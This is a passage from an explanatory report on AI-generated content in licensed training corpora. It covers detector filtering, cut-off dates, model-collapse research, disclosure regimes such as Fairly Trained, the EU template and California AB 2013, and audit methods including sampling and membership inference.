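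That estimate is easy to get wrong. Running the same detector again on the cleaned corpus finds almost nothing, because the filter has already removed what that detector recognises. The developer could instead work backwards from the share of items flagged:

synthetic share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

When the detector flags 18.8% of items, the formula correctly gives a starting AI share of 20%. With the new generator, the detector flags only 10.8%. A developer who still believed that it caught 90% of AI items would calculate a starting share of 11% and conclude that about 1.2% remained after filtering, when the real figure was 11.2%. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on up-to-date tests of the detector on the tools contributors are using now.

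Filtering helps model quality much more than it helps support a "no AI" claim. In the regression theory, the permanent error that synthetic data causes is proportional to the square of its share, so cutting the share from 20% to 2.5% reduces that error by a factor of about 66. The weaker filter still reduces it about threefold. These estimates assume that the missed items are as inaccurate as the ones the filter caught.

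### Labels and detectors

Filtering by contributor label is the cheapest method and removes almost no human-made work, since few people would mark a photograph as AI-generated. Dropping every labelled image from Adobe Stock in March 2026 would have left 461.9 million items. If one in ten of those were an unlabelled AI image, running the 90% detector on them would cut the AI share to about 1.1%, but would also remove about 4.2 million human-made items.

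Developers who collect images from the web have no such labels, and several routinely screen them with AI-image detectors. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, lists three recent systems that use a detector as a first-pass filter, alongside checks for watermarks and compression damage. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an in-house detector for removing AI images from a corpus of 1.2 billion samples. The developers had found that even a small fraction of AI images could disrupt training and give the model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture.

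*Wan* (2025), on a family of video models, states that generated images can significantly degrade performance even when they make up less than 10% of the training data. Adobe reported a share of 5% for the early Firefly model, and an Adobe employee said those images had improved the training data. Both statements summarise companies' own experience, so they are weaker evidence than a published comparison. Both could be true, because Adobe's contributors and moderators had selected the images in its library, while nobody had done that for a web crawl. But the Wan team was willing to discard training data because of its finding, which suggests that the effect was noticeable.

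Tencent ran a detector on each image in the training data for its image model HunyuanImage 3.0 and also removed every image from any source with a high proportion of AI content, according to *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). Removing whole sources can catch AI images that the detector misses, and a stock library could apply the same rule to contributors' accounts.

Suppose a detector catches half of the images from a particular generator and wrongly flags 1% of photographs. If one contributor uploads 1,000 unlabelled images from that generator and another uploads 1,000 photographs, the detector will flag about 500 of the first contributor's files and about 10 of the second's. A rule that drops any account with more than 20% of its files flagged would remove all the AI images and keep all the photographs, even though the detector misses half of the AI images. The rule would work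 less well on accounts that mix the two, and it could wrongly drop a photographer whose editing style regularly sets off the detector. It also requires the aggregator to supply account identifiers with the files.

General quality filters are no substitute for an AI detector and could even raise the synthetic share of a corpus. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French language models, describes a test of how several quality classifiers ranked benchmark questions hidden in a large web corpus. The DCLM project's classifier ranked them so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would have made them about 20 times as common. Its training examples of good text included instructions written by a language model. The test used benchmark questions rather than AI-generated articles, so it is only an inference that the classifier would also rank a chatbot's prose highly.

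Openly documented text collections do not necessarily check for AI text either. Kandpal and colleagues kept collections of model-written text out of the Common Pile, but none of the filters they describe applying before training targets AI-generated text. The filters covered language, text quality, length, likelihood, toxicity, personal information and boilerplate, and they cut one set of openly licensed web pages from about 51 million documents to 6.9 million. The likelihood filter discards very improbable text, which is more likely to be garbled scanned text than chatbot output. A blog post written with a chatbot and published under an open licence could therefore still be in the corpus.

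### Cut-off dates and old books

Filtering by cut-off date requires no detector. An item that a library took in before generators were in wide use is almost certainly human-made, even if a detector flags it. The library's upload record is better evidence of when the item arrived than the date stored in the file, which a contributor can change.

Using dates also reduces the number of human items that detectors remove by mistake. If 600,000 of the million items predate generators, the developer needs to filter only the other 400,000, and the 90% detector removes 2,000 human items instead of 8,000. The older music that the detector ResNet18 mistook for AI would never go through the filter.

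In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book database company, was offering to source printed books in bulk for AI developers. According to The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*, the company argued that books printed before 2022 cannot contain AI-generated text. That is nearly true. OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but very few books printed before 2022 are likely to contain its output.

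ISBNdb deleted the offer on 30 July. 404 Media quoted the company as saying that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page was "a test of market interest". The episode therefore shows what a data company thought AI developers would pay for, but it is not evidence that anyone bought books from ISBNdb.

Other companies do buy books. Court records showed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown them away, according to Sataua (2026) in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was spam*. Anthropic says it buys through ordinary commercial channels and does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, 404 Media followed a tracking device hidden in a book to a Las Vegas warehouse where Amazon scans and destroys books for AI training data. One bookseller's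 weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds after April 2026, according to Toohey (2026) in *AI companies are buying up old books*. The buyers in these bulk orders are usually anonymous, and TechSpot notes that the titles covered unrelated subjects.

It is less clear whether these buyers want old books because the books are free of AI text. The law gives them another reason, since the fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covered books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, partly because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company had destroyed. More suggestively, a company called 2077AI asked several Dutch antiquarian booksellers for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, for shipment to China. Those are the newest books that a 2022 cut-off would allow. But the request did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions.

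Old printed books give a developer strong grounds for claiming that humans wrote its data, but no grounds for claiming consent. A second-hand bookseller can provide a receipt, but not the author's permission or a licence to train.

A cut-off prevents the model from learning anything from later material. A language model trained only on books from before 2022 would not know of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and would lack words and usages that have become common since. An image model with the same cut-off would not know what newer phones, cars and public figures look like. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much quality a model loses this way. The loss probably affects mainly questions about the recent past, so a developer could use old material for most of its training and add a smaller, carefully filtered set of recent work.

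Old material may also be too scarce to use alone. Institutional Books 1.0, a documented collection of scanned library books, holds 242 billion tokens, according to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*. That is less than 2% of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. Scanning also adds errors, and the project still needs to improve its handling of text in columns and non-Latin alphabets. Images are in short supply too. Adobe Stock had about 330 million items without an AI label in May 2023, roughly a third of the number of images that Adobe used for Firefly Image Model 5.

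### Screening a corpus as a whole

A developer that only wants to know which archives, or which parts of one, look most contaminated may not need to judge every item. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method that scores whole text collections, or shards of them, before training. The method does not require knowing which model wrote the synthetic text.

The method calculates three statistics for each document. The first is lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total, which tends to be lower in repetitive machine text. The second is how steeply frequency falls from common phrases to rare ones, since generators tend to underuse rare phrases. The third is how much the document's predictability varies across three small language models from different families. It tends to vary less for AI text than for human text.

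Next, the method averages each statistic over the documents in the shard, ignoring the most extreme 10% at each end, and compares the results with a reference sample of text known to predate generators. The score is a Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f contains the shard's three statistics, μ contains their averages in the clean sample, and Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together, in clean text. If the statistics varied independently, the distance would be the square root of the sum of their squared deviations, with each deviation measured in standard deviations. A shard that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the clean averages would score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

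Finally, the developer needs a threshold. Myakala and colleagues repeatedly draw samples from a separate pool of clean text, score them, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of clean samples exceed. The developer then removes the highest-scoring shards until the score of the rest falls below the threshold.

The method needed the separate pool to keep false positives near the intended 5%. When the threshold came directly from the 15 documents used to fit the clean averages, the method wrongly flagged 21.1% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, about four times the intended rate. With the separate pool, the false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% in every domain. These figures are encouraging for legal and medical archives, where human writing is naturally repetitive, but all the "human" documents in the test except the source code came from templates, and real contracts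 are more varied.

The test of severity was also easy. It used clean sentences mixed with repetitive hand-written templates, and lexical diversity alone tracked the synthetic share slightly better than the combined score did (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.93). Fluent text from a good chatbot would be less obviously repetitive. The other two statistics are meant for such text, which this part of the study did not include.

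They then tried to show that pruning restores quality. They hid eight invented facts in a small corpus that was 70% synthetic, fine-tuned a small language model on it, and checked how many facts the model had learned. Without pruning, it learned all eight when the synthetic text came from templates and seven when a language model had written it. The contamination had done no damage that pruning could repair, probably because the training repeated the tiny corpus often enough for the model to memorise the facts. Scores changed only when they removed 75% of the shards, which was more than the synthetic share. This deleted documents that contained the facts, and the scores fell to six and five out of eight.

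That result provides little evidence about whether contamination harms larger models, but it does illustrate how pruning too hard removes good data. The loss may also be uneven. Myakala and colleagues warn that their method could wrongly flag work by non-native speakers and plain-language writing, both already scarce in training corpora.

Computing time is another obstacle. Running the three small models on a billion tokens would take one processor core roughly five to ten months. Running them only on borderline shards saves 62% of that time, and graphics processors would presumably save far more, though the researchers had none to test. A developer could still apply the method to a sample from each archive before signing a licence, which would take little computing time.

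### Whether quality recovers

Few studies filter a contaminated corpus and then train on what is left. The clearest is Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles, had each model write continuations, and mixed these with human text. They repeated the process for nine generations, with no labels in the training data to show which texts were synthetic.

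The detector was a small classifier trained on text from 27 language models. On familiar kinds of text, its AUC, the probability that it rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, was 0.986. On unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, which it had not trained on, its AUC fell to 0.943 and its accuracy fell from 95% to 86%.

They drew a new training set at random, favoring texts the detector judged more likely to be human, rather than deleting the ones it flagged. No text could appear more than ten times. This approach suits an uncertain detector because a human article that looks slightly suspicious is sampled less often instead of being removed.

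Drayson and colleagues count a model as collapsed if it performs worse when trained on human and synthetic text than on the human text alone. By that definition, only the unfiltered models collapsed. After nine generations, the filtered models had 1.5% to 26% lower perplexity than the unfiltered ones, depending on the model, how it generated text, and the mix of human and synthetic text. When human and synthetic texts were equally common, the filtered models did better than models trained on the human text alone.

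Quality recovered in this experiment with some synthetic text still in the mix. The researchers take the improvement over human-only training as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But their method also drew 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contained, so part of the gain may have come from more training.

The synthetic text was also easier to filter out than AI text in a licensed archive would be. It came from small models, and in the unfiltered chain it became easier to detect as it drifted away from human writing. A detector of this kind is most reliable on the text that would do the most harm, which helps with model quality but not with provenance claims, since a well-written AI article that slips through makes "human-written" just as false as a bad one.

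The models had 117 and 360 million parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned them. A similar test at commercial scale would train separate models from scratch on a contaminated corpus, the same corpus after filtering, and a clean corpus the same size as the filtered one. The clean corpus is needed to separate the effect of the remaining synthetic items from the effect of having less data.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, study the same question theoretically. In the replace setting, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the estimate drifts a little further from the truth with each generation. Earlier theory showed that developers could stop this by increasing the amount of synthetic data faster than the number of generations. Han and colleagues instead train a small neural network to select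 synthetic examples that pull the estimate back towards the truth, more strongly when the error is larger. They prove that the error then shrinks towards zero.

The paper's abstract states that this works with samples of constant size. But the proof assumes that the random noise shrinks to zero over successive rounds, which in practice means samples must keep growing, if only slowly. The network must also learn from examples that a person or another program has already marked as good or bad, so the method still depends on some trusted data. The guarantee covers simple statistical distributions such as the bell curve, not language models or image generators.

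### Contamination that comes back

A filtered corpus can become contaminated again because libraries keep accepting new work. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, June 2026) describes this with the mathematics of infectious disease. In Wang's model, contaminated corpora "infect" the AI models trained on them, and those models' output infects further corpora. Filtering cures a corpus and retraining on clean data cures a model, but either can be reinfected.

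The reproduction number, R₀, indicates whether contamination spreads. Above 1 it settles in permanently, and below 1 it dies out:

R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

The β terms are the monthly rates at which models contaminate corpora and corpora contaminate models. The γ terms are the rates of cleaning and retraining, and the μ terms are the rates at which old corpora and models go out of use. Wang's baseline figures give R₀ = √[(0.216 × 0.340) / (0.119 × 0.090)] = 2.62, compared with 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. The rate of detecting and removing synthetic data, γ_D, affects R₀ most.

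Wang sets the baseline γ_D at 0.099, roughly a detector's 85% true-positive rate multiplied by the 12% of platforms assumed to use one. With the other rates unchanged, γ_D would have to reach about 0.80 to bring R₀ below 1. The existing detector would reach that value if about 94% of platforms used it, whereas a perfect detector on the same 12% of platforms would raise γ_D only to 0.12. On these assumptions, getting more platforms to filter would lower R₀ far more than improving the detectors.

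The figures are rough guesses, which Wang calls illustrative. The model treats a corpus as either infected or clean, although real contamination varies in degree. It also describes the web as a whole, whereas a single library can protect itself by refusing AI uploads or scanning uploads on arrival, whatever other platforms do.

Wang also ran 1,088 small experiments with GPT-2 to see whether synthetic text from several models does less harm than the same amount from one. Mixing sources lowered perplexity by about 2 points, a barely significant difference, when all the training data was synthetic, and had no benefit when half of it was. A stock library full of images from many generators is therefore probably not much safer than one full of images from a single generator, though nobody has run the same test on images.

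In Wang's preferred version of the model, contamination can surge again after a clean-up before it settles. Developers who renew a licence each year face a similar risk, because each delivery may include work from generators that are new to their detector. They can rescan older deliveries when the detector improves, which would turn some of the 11.2% cases into 2.5% cases.

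## Certification and disclosure records: what assurances are checked against

A developer that filters its corpus has some idea of what remains in it, but customers see only the provenance claim. They can look for a certificate, read the training-data summary that European or Californian law requires, or rely on a contract. The records behind these assurances usually document who granted a licence but seldom how contributors made their work.

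| Assurance | Who makes the statement | Evidence shown | Who checks it, and when | Must it report contributors' AI work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly Trained certificate | Developer | Written submission | Fairly Trained, on application and then yearly | Unclear |
| EU training summary | Developer | Completed public form | The EU's AI Office may check the form, but not individual works | No, if the data is commercially licensed |
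| California AB 2013 | Developer | Page on its own website | The state, if it brings a case | Probably not |
| Supply contract | Supplier of the data | A promise, plus records if the contract allows an audit | Developer or its auditor, as agreed | Only if the contract requires it |

### Fairly Trained

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that launched in January 2024, certifies generative AI models whose developers have permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* allows four kinds of training data: data the developer owns, data in the public domain worldwide, data under a suitable open licence, and data that a party with the necessary rights has supplied under contract, explicitly for training. The developer must also have a "robust process" for checking its suppliers' rights, and another for recording which data it used in each training run.

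Applicants to Fairly Trained fill in a short form, send a written submission and pay a fee of $150 to $500, depending on their revenue. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. It re-evaluates each certificate every year, for a fee of $500 to $6,000. The published process does not include an inspection of the data, and those fees could hardly pay for a close look at hundreds of millions of images. According to its *FAQs*, Fairly Trained expects developers to report any change between reviews that would make them lose the certificate, and it can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges.

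A certificate therefore shows that a developer gave an outside body a satisfactory written account of its sources. That is better evidence than an unsupported claim, but the account can be no more accurate than the developer's knowledge of its data.

Suppose a developer licenses the stock library that holds the AI-generated harbour image, then applies for a Fairly Trained certificate. Fairly Trained counts a licence from a stock library or record label as consent, but it also applies its sourcing requirements to models used to generate "any synthetic data you use". The model that generated the harbour image was trained on scraped photographs, so it would fail those requirements.

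The wording favours applying that requirement to the harbour image, since it makes no exception for synthetic data that somebody else generated. Its apparent purpose does too, because a developer could otherwise avoid the requirement by licensing the same pictures from a library instead of generating them.

The context suggests a narrower meaning. The same sentence covers third-party models that the developer uses, and a developer can choose those but not its contributors' tools. The wider reading would also be hard to satisfy. Adobe Stock doesn't record which generator made each image, so a developer that trained on the site's labelled AI images could not show that the generators met the requirement. A developer that left those images out could still have unlabelled ones in its training data.

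Fairly Trained does not resolve this in its rules or FAQs. In the FAQs, it defends accepting an aggregator's consent as a way to distinguish developers that license data from those that scrape it, and acknowledges that creators disagree about whether each creator's consent should be required. That disagreement is about contributors, not the photographers whose work trained the generator a contributor used. When VentureBeat asked about Adobe and Shutterstock at the launch, the founder, Ed Newton-Rex, declined to comment on models that Fairly Trained had not certified.

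Fairly Trained could settle much of the uncertainty by asking applicants whether their suppliers accept AI-generated work and, if so, whether they excluded everything labelled as such. It already requires a similar disclosure for products built from several models, such as image generators, which often include a separate text encoder to convert the customer's prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Since August 2024, a company that certifies only some of its models has had to tell users which parts of the product lack a certificate, according to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*.

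### The EU's training summary

Developers that have released a general-purpose AI model in the EU since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have until August 2027 for older models. If a developer trains a model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

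What the developer must disclose about the harbour image depends on how it got it.

| How the developer got the image | What it must disclose |
|---|---|
| Generated it, or had someone generate it | That it used synthetic data, and which model produced it |
| Licensed it from a library acting for the rightsholders | That it has such licences, and that they cover images |
| Obtained it in a private dataset without such a licence | The dataset's name if publicly known, or otherwise a general description, with synthetic content as one example of what to include |
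| Downloaded it in a small public dataset | A general description, with the same example |
| Scraped it from the web | The kinds of site and the most important domains |

The Commission requires little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the licences. This reasoning works for a photographer who dealt with the library, but not for people whose pictures went into training the contributor's image generator.

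The Commission anticipated the problem for data that developers generate themselves. If the generator is not on the market, the developer may have to describe the generator's training data, partly to prevent the use of synthetic data to get around the rest of the form. The form has no equivalent requirement for generators that contributors used.

The synthetic-data section covers only data created "by or on behalf of the provider", so it does not cover AI images that contributors make to sell through a licensed library. Developers normally report each dataset in a single section, "except in the case of synthetic data". That exception could be read to mean that a library with AI images belongs in two sections, but the contributors are not working for the developer. The synthetic-data section would apply if a library generated images to fill a developer's order.

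Developers can volunteer more in the comment fields. They must describe the types of content in the training data and report accurately and in good faith, so a developer whose images were half AI-generated would struggle to justify listing only "photography". The Commission does not require developers to give the exact mix of sources.

### What developers with licensed data have filed

Adobe's decision not to mention contributors' AI images in its 2025 summary is probably consistent with the template. Adobe also reported obtaining images and video from third parties outside its commercial licences, but the published form omits the general description of those datasets, where the template suggests mentioning synthetic content. This omission is harder to defend. AIAL noted a missing field in its evaluation, presumably this one.

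Bria, an Israeli company that makes image generators for businesses, makes a stronger claim than Adobe. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published on 2 August, Bria reports training its models on 479 million licensed images, all "human-created". Its suppliers must warrant that their content is original and made by people. Bria keeps a catalogue that links each image to its origin, and it periodically audits its suppliers. It does not report in the summary what the audits have found or whether they check for AI-generated images.

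A supplier can give that warranty honestly only if it has good reason to believe its contributors did not use generators. If one in every thousand files were an AI-generated image that the suppliers' checks missed, Bria's corpus would contain 479,000 of them.

The "human-created" claim also covers only the images. Bria answered "no" to the question about synthetic data, but added that it uses captions generated by third-party AI models. The answer is correct because the template excludes AI-written descriptions of images from its definition of synthetic data. Bria trained FIBO, one of its models, on up to 120 billion tokens of captions. A customer who wanted a model free of unlicensed work would need to know what data the captioning models were trained on.

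Bria 3.2's text encoder is T5, which Google trained on a cleaned-up crawl of the web, and FIBO's is a language model from Hugging Face that learned largely from web data, code and mathematics. Bria states that it makes no representation about the provenance of that data. Its earlier filing for Bria 3.2, *Summary of Training General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), listed model dependencies as "N/A". That was arguably correct, because the field covers only models that the developer has modified, and Bria describes its newer disclosure as voluntary. But readers of the earlier filing would not have learned that part of the product was trained on scraped text.

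Getty Images (2026) also reports 479 million human-created images and no synthetic data. Its current generator is built on Bria's FIBO Lite, and the images came from Getty and Bria's other suppliers. Getty's ban on AI images at iStock therefore protects only part of the training data. For the rest, Getty depends on the suppliers' warranties and Bria's audits. It describes these in nearly the same words as Bria does, and the two filings report the same set of checks.

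### Grades and enforcement

Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit of AIAL and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla present a way to grade these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). An evaluator rates up to 242 items as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, then averages the ratings into grades for transparency and usefulness, giving more weight to the important items. A second person verifies the ratings.

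The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, since the evaluators do not have the training data. A model trained only on licensed data has relatively little to disclose, so it can score well with a short summary. AI Accountability Lab's *FIBO* (2026) gave Bria's summary 87% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The section on synthetic data got full marks for transparency, but the section on private data got 66%, because Bria described its licensed datasets in less detail than the template encourages.

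The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a developer used a particular work, so it could penalise a missing answer much more easily than discover that a claim of "human-created" material was false.

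Compliance has improved but remains patchy. Blankvoort and colleagues found only four labelled summaries in January. By early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the group had found 80 and thought that 46 other models, including Bria's FIBO 1.5, needed one. The AI Office was investigating compliance. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises wording such as "may use", which leaves it unclear whether a developer did something, and reports similar vagueness about synthetic data.

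### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their websites before releasing the system to Californians or substantially changing it. The requirement also covers systems released since 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the twelve required items, including whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". The law defines synthetic data generation as a process that uses "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics.

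A developer that licensed a contaminated library could probably answer "no" to this item. A contributor's use of Midjourney arguably fits the definition, with Midjourney's training pictures as the seed data, but the item concerns the new system's development, and its developer did not run that process. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also suggests that lawmakers had developers' own methods in mind, because it listed synthetic data separately from the questions about datasets. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) shows that the legislature kept the wording when it amended the section in 2025.

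Two other items might reveal the AI images. For labelled datasets, developers must describe the types of labels. If Adobe Stock's AI flag came with the files, a strict reading would require the developer to mention it, though the developer might argue that only captions and keywords count. Developers must also disclose any cleaning of the data and its purpose, so a developer would have to report filtering out AI images but not leaving them all in.

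AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and the state justice department has requested money to do so. The disclosures so far are general. OpenAI's, for example, groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data.

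xAI has challenged California's AI training-transparency law, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague and would force the company to give up trade secrets. California answers that the summaries the law requires are factual product information and need only be general. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, criticising xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply. At the hearing, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That limit could affect any later attempt to make developers report AI material in licensed data.

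California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), which Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 and had amended four times by late April, also concerns individual copyrighted works in training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the bill an impossible standard because developers would have to identify every registered work they had used. A supporter could reply that a developer who licenses its data already has a list of files and suppliers. That list would cover the harbour image itself, but not the photographs that trained its generator, because the developer never had them.

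### Warranties and audit rights

A private contract can require more than any of these public schemes, but its value depends on exactly what the supplier promises. A supplier can truthfully warrant its rights in the AI-generated harbour image, but not that a human made it. A library that accepts AI uploads could warrant human authorship only for images without AI labels, and would have to accept the risk that some of those are also AI-generated.

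If a supplier breaks a warranty, the developer can normally claim compensation for its loss, but that loss would be hard to prove for one picture among millions. The contract can avoid this problem by setting the remedy in advance, such as a refund for each AI-generated item or the right to end the agreement if the share of AI-generated items exceeds a limit. The supplier then has a financial reason to look for such items.

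An audit right lets the developer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the supplier's records. An audit that covers only signed licences would not find the harbour image, because its licence is in order. A more useful clause would let the auditor choose files at random and request evidence of how the contributors made them, such as the original camera file or the layers of an illustration. If 3,000 random files were all human-made, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the AI share was below 0.1%. In a corpus the size of Bria's, a share below 0.1% could still include hundreds of thousands of AI-generated images.

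The developer can usually audit only the company it deals with. If the library has no right to demand camera files from its contributors, an audit will show that the evidence is missing but cannot produce it.

### What an indemnity shows

Customers can understand an indemnity more easily than an audit. MarTech's *Legal risks loom for Firefly users* reports that marketers at large companies worried about lawsuits after the 2024 Bloomberg report on Firefly. An indemnity addresses that worry directly, and the developer can price it like insurance.

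Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers and expects two claims a year against them, at a cost of $250,000 each. The indemnity costs $50 per customer a year, which the developer can add to the price. The cost depends on how often people sue and how much they win, and a developer can reduce it by blocking famous characters in its outputs. The photographers whose work trained the harbour generator would rarely have a claim over a particular output, so their lack of consent adds almost nothing to the cost.

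A broad, uncapped indemnity is some evidence about sourcing, because a developer that had trained on pirated films would expect expensive claims. A capped indemnity that covers only certain uses is much weaker evidence. Bria advertises full indemnification "backed by documented chain of custody" and tells customers that it knows "exactly where every output comes from". Its catalogue may justify that for the images, but Bria's own filing contradicts it for the text encoders.

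### Records that travel with the work

Metadata could give auditors some of the evidence they lack. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has published provenance standards for datasets that include a field for how the data was generated. One entry can describe a purely synthetic dataset, but a stock library that mixes AI-generated and human-made work needs a record for each item.

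Content Credentials are attached to individual files. Bria adds them to its models' outputs, so if a contributor uploaded a Bria picture with its credentials intact, the library could record which company's tool had made it. A developer that licensed the picture could then look up Bria's training summary. The EU template already has developers do something similar for synthetic data they generate themselves, by naming the generator and linking to its summary where one is available.

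Extending the link to contributed work would require libraries to store the name of each tool and pass it on with the files, and the companies that make those tools to provide useful summaries. AIAL gave Midjourney's summary a D for transparency, one of the lowest grades it has awarded.

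## Technical audits: testing a claim from the data or the model

Certifiers and regulators mostly work from what developers write about their data. A technical audit tests those statements against the data, the finished model or the records of the training run. What it can establish depends largely on which of these the developer lets the auditor see.

### Tracing datasets to their sources

An auditor with access to the dataset can start with its paperwork. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, did this when it traced 44 popular collections of fine-tuning text, containing 1,858 datasets (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023).

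Developers often download such datasets from hosting sites, which display a licence for each one. The annotators gathered every licence that anyone had reported for a dataset, then looked for one that its creators had attached to the data, not just to the accompanying code. They sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adaptations to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms. They also checked about 500 academic papers to find where the text came from.

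| Hosting site | Datasets with no licence shown | Datasets whose entry was too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After the tracing, only 31% of the datasets still had no licence. The last column overstates the problem because it counts a blank entry as too permissive if the creators had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. GitHub listed 58 datasets (3%) under a commercial licence although their creators had restricted them in this way, and another 112 under one although the annotators found no licence for the data. Many of these mistakes arose because people assumed that the licence on a project's code also covered its data.

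The annotators recorded the terms the creators stated but did not establish whether the creators had the right to set them. Many had only compiled text that other people had posted online, so a dataset with a clearly documented licence could still involve licence laundering.

### Where the trail stops

The annotators could often tell that a model had written a dataset because its creators had said so. Synthetic datasets made up 45.5% of those with non-commercial or academic-only licences and about 13% of the others. The licence alone would not have shown that a dataset was synthetic. Mahari and colleagues give the example of the coding model WizardCoder, which its developers licensed for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using that output for competing models.

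Stock libraries have no equivalent of those academic papers. The contributor who generated the harbour image accepted the same agreement as the one who photographed the harbour. An auditor who traces either file finds a contributor's account and a valid contract, neither of which identifies any model used to make the image.

### Sampling the items

An auditor can also inspect a random sample of the items. Even a modest sample can put a limit on the synthetic share, almost regardless of the size of the corpus. If 1% of a corpus were AI-generated, the chance that 300 random items included no AI work would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of items gives the approximate limit when the auditor finds no AI work.

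This works only if the auditor can judge every item correctly. If the auditor relies on a detector that catches half of the AI images, 300 clean results rule out only shares above about 2%. If the detector catches a tenth of them, the same results rule out only shares above about 10%. False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of photographs would flag about three in an entirely human-made sample of 300. The auditor would need other evidence to clear them.

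Evidence that a person made an item might be the original camera file or the layers of a drawing, but some contributors will have lost theirs. Suppose an auditor checks one item from each of 300 contributors, 30 of whom cannot produce any evidence, and finds no AI work among the other 270 items. If all 30 missing cases were AI-generated, the true share could be as high as about 13%. An auditor who counted them as passes would report an upper limit of 1%.

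The auditor should draw the sample from the list of files that the developer trained on, since a sample of the whole library would measure the library's AI share instead. Upload dates can make the sample more efficient. If half of the files on the list entered the library before image generators were in wide use, the auditor can take all 300 items from the newer half. Finding no AI-generated items then limits the AI share of the whole list to about 0.5%.

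Sampling can measure consent only if contributors also name their tools, which Adobe does not require.

### Membership inference

Customers and artists usually have access only to the finished model. They can use membership inference to test whether a given item was in its training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied this method as a privacy risk, for example to patients whose hospital records were used to train a model. Models tend to fit their training examples slightly better than other data. A language model usually assigns a higher probability to a passage it trained on, so the auditor measures the model's error on the passage and infers membership if the error is low enough.

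But an item can have a low error for other reasons, as when a sentence is so clichéd that it is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. The auditor needs to know how the same model would have scored if the developer had left the item out of the training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot find this out for large commercial models, because they do not know the rest of the training set and cannot afford to retrain the model. Without that comparison, nobody can put a limit on the test's false-positive rate, and a developer can always answer that a positive result is a mistake.

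Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate from text that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training. Those articles cover different events, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to membership. Unpublished drafts of the same work are a better match, but publishing a work changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it had trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about them. A photographer could have the same problem if contributors had used image generators to imitate the photographer's style.

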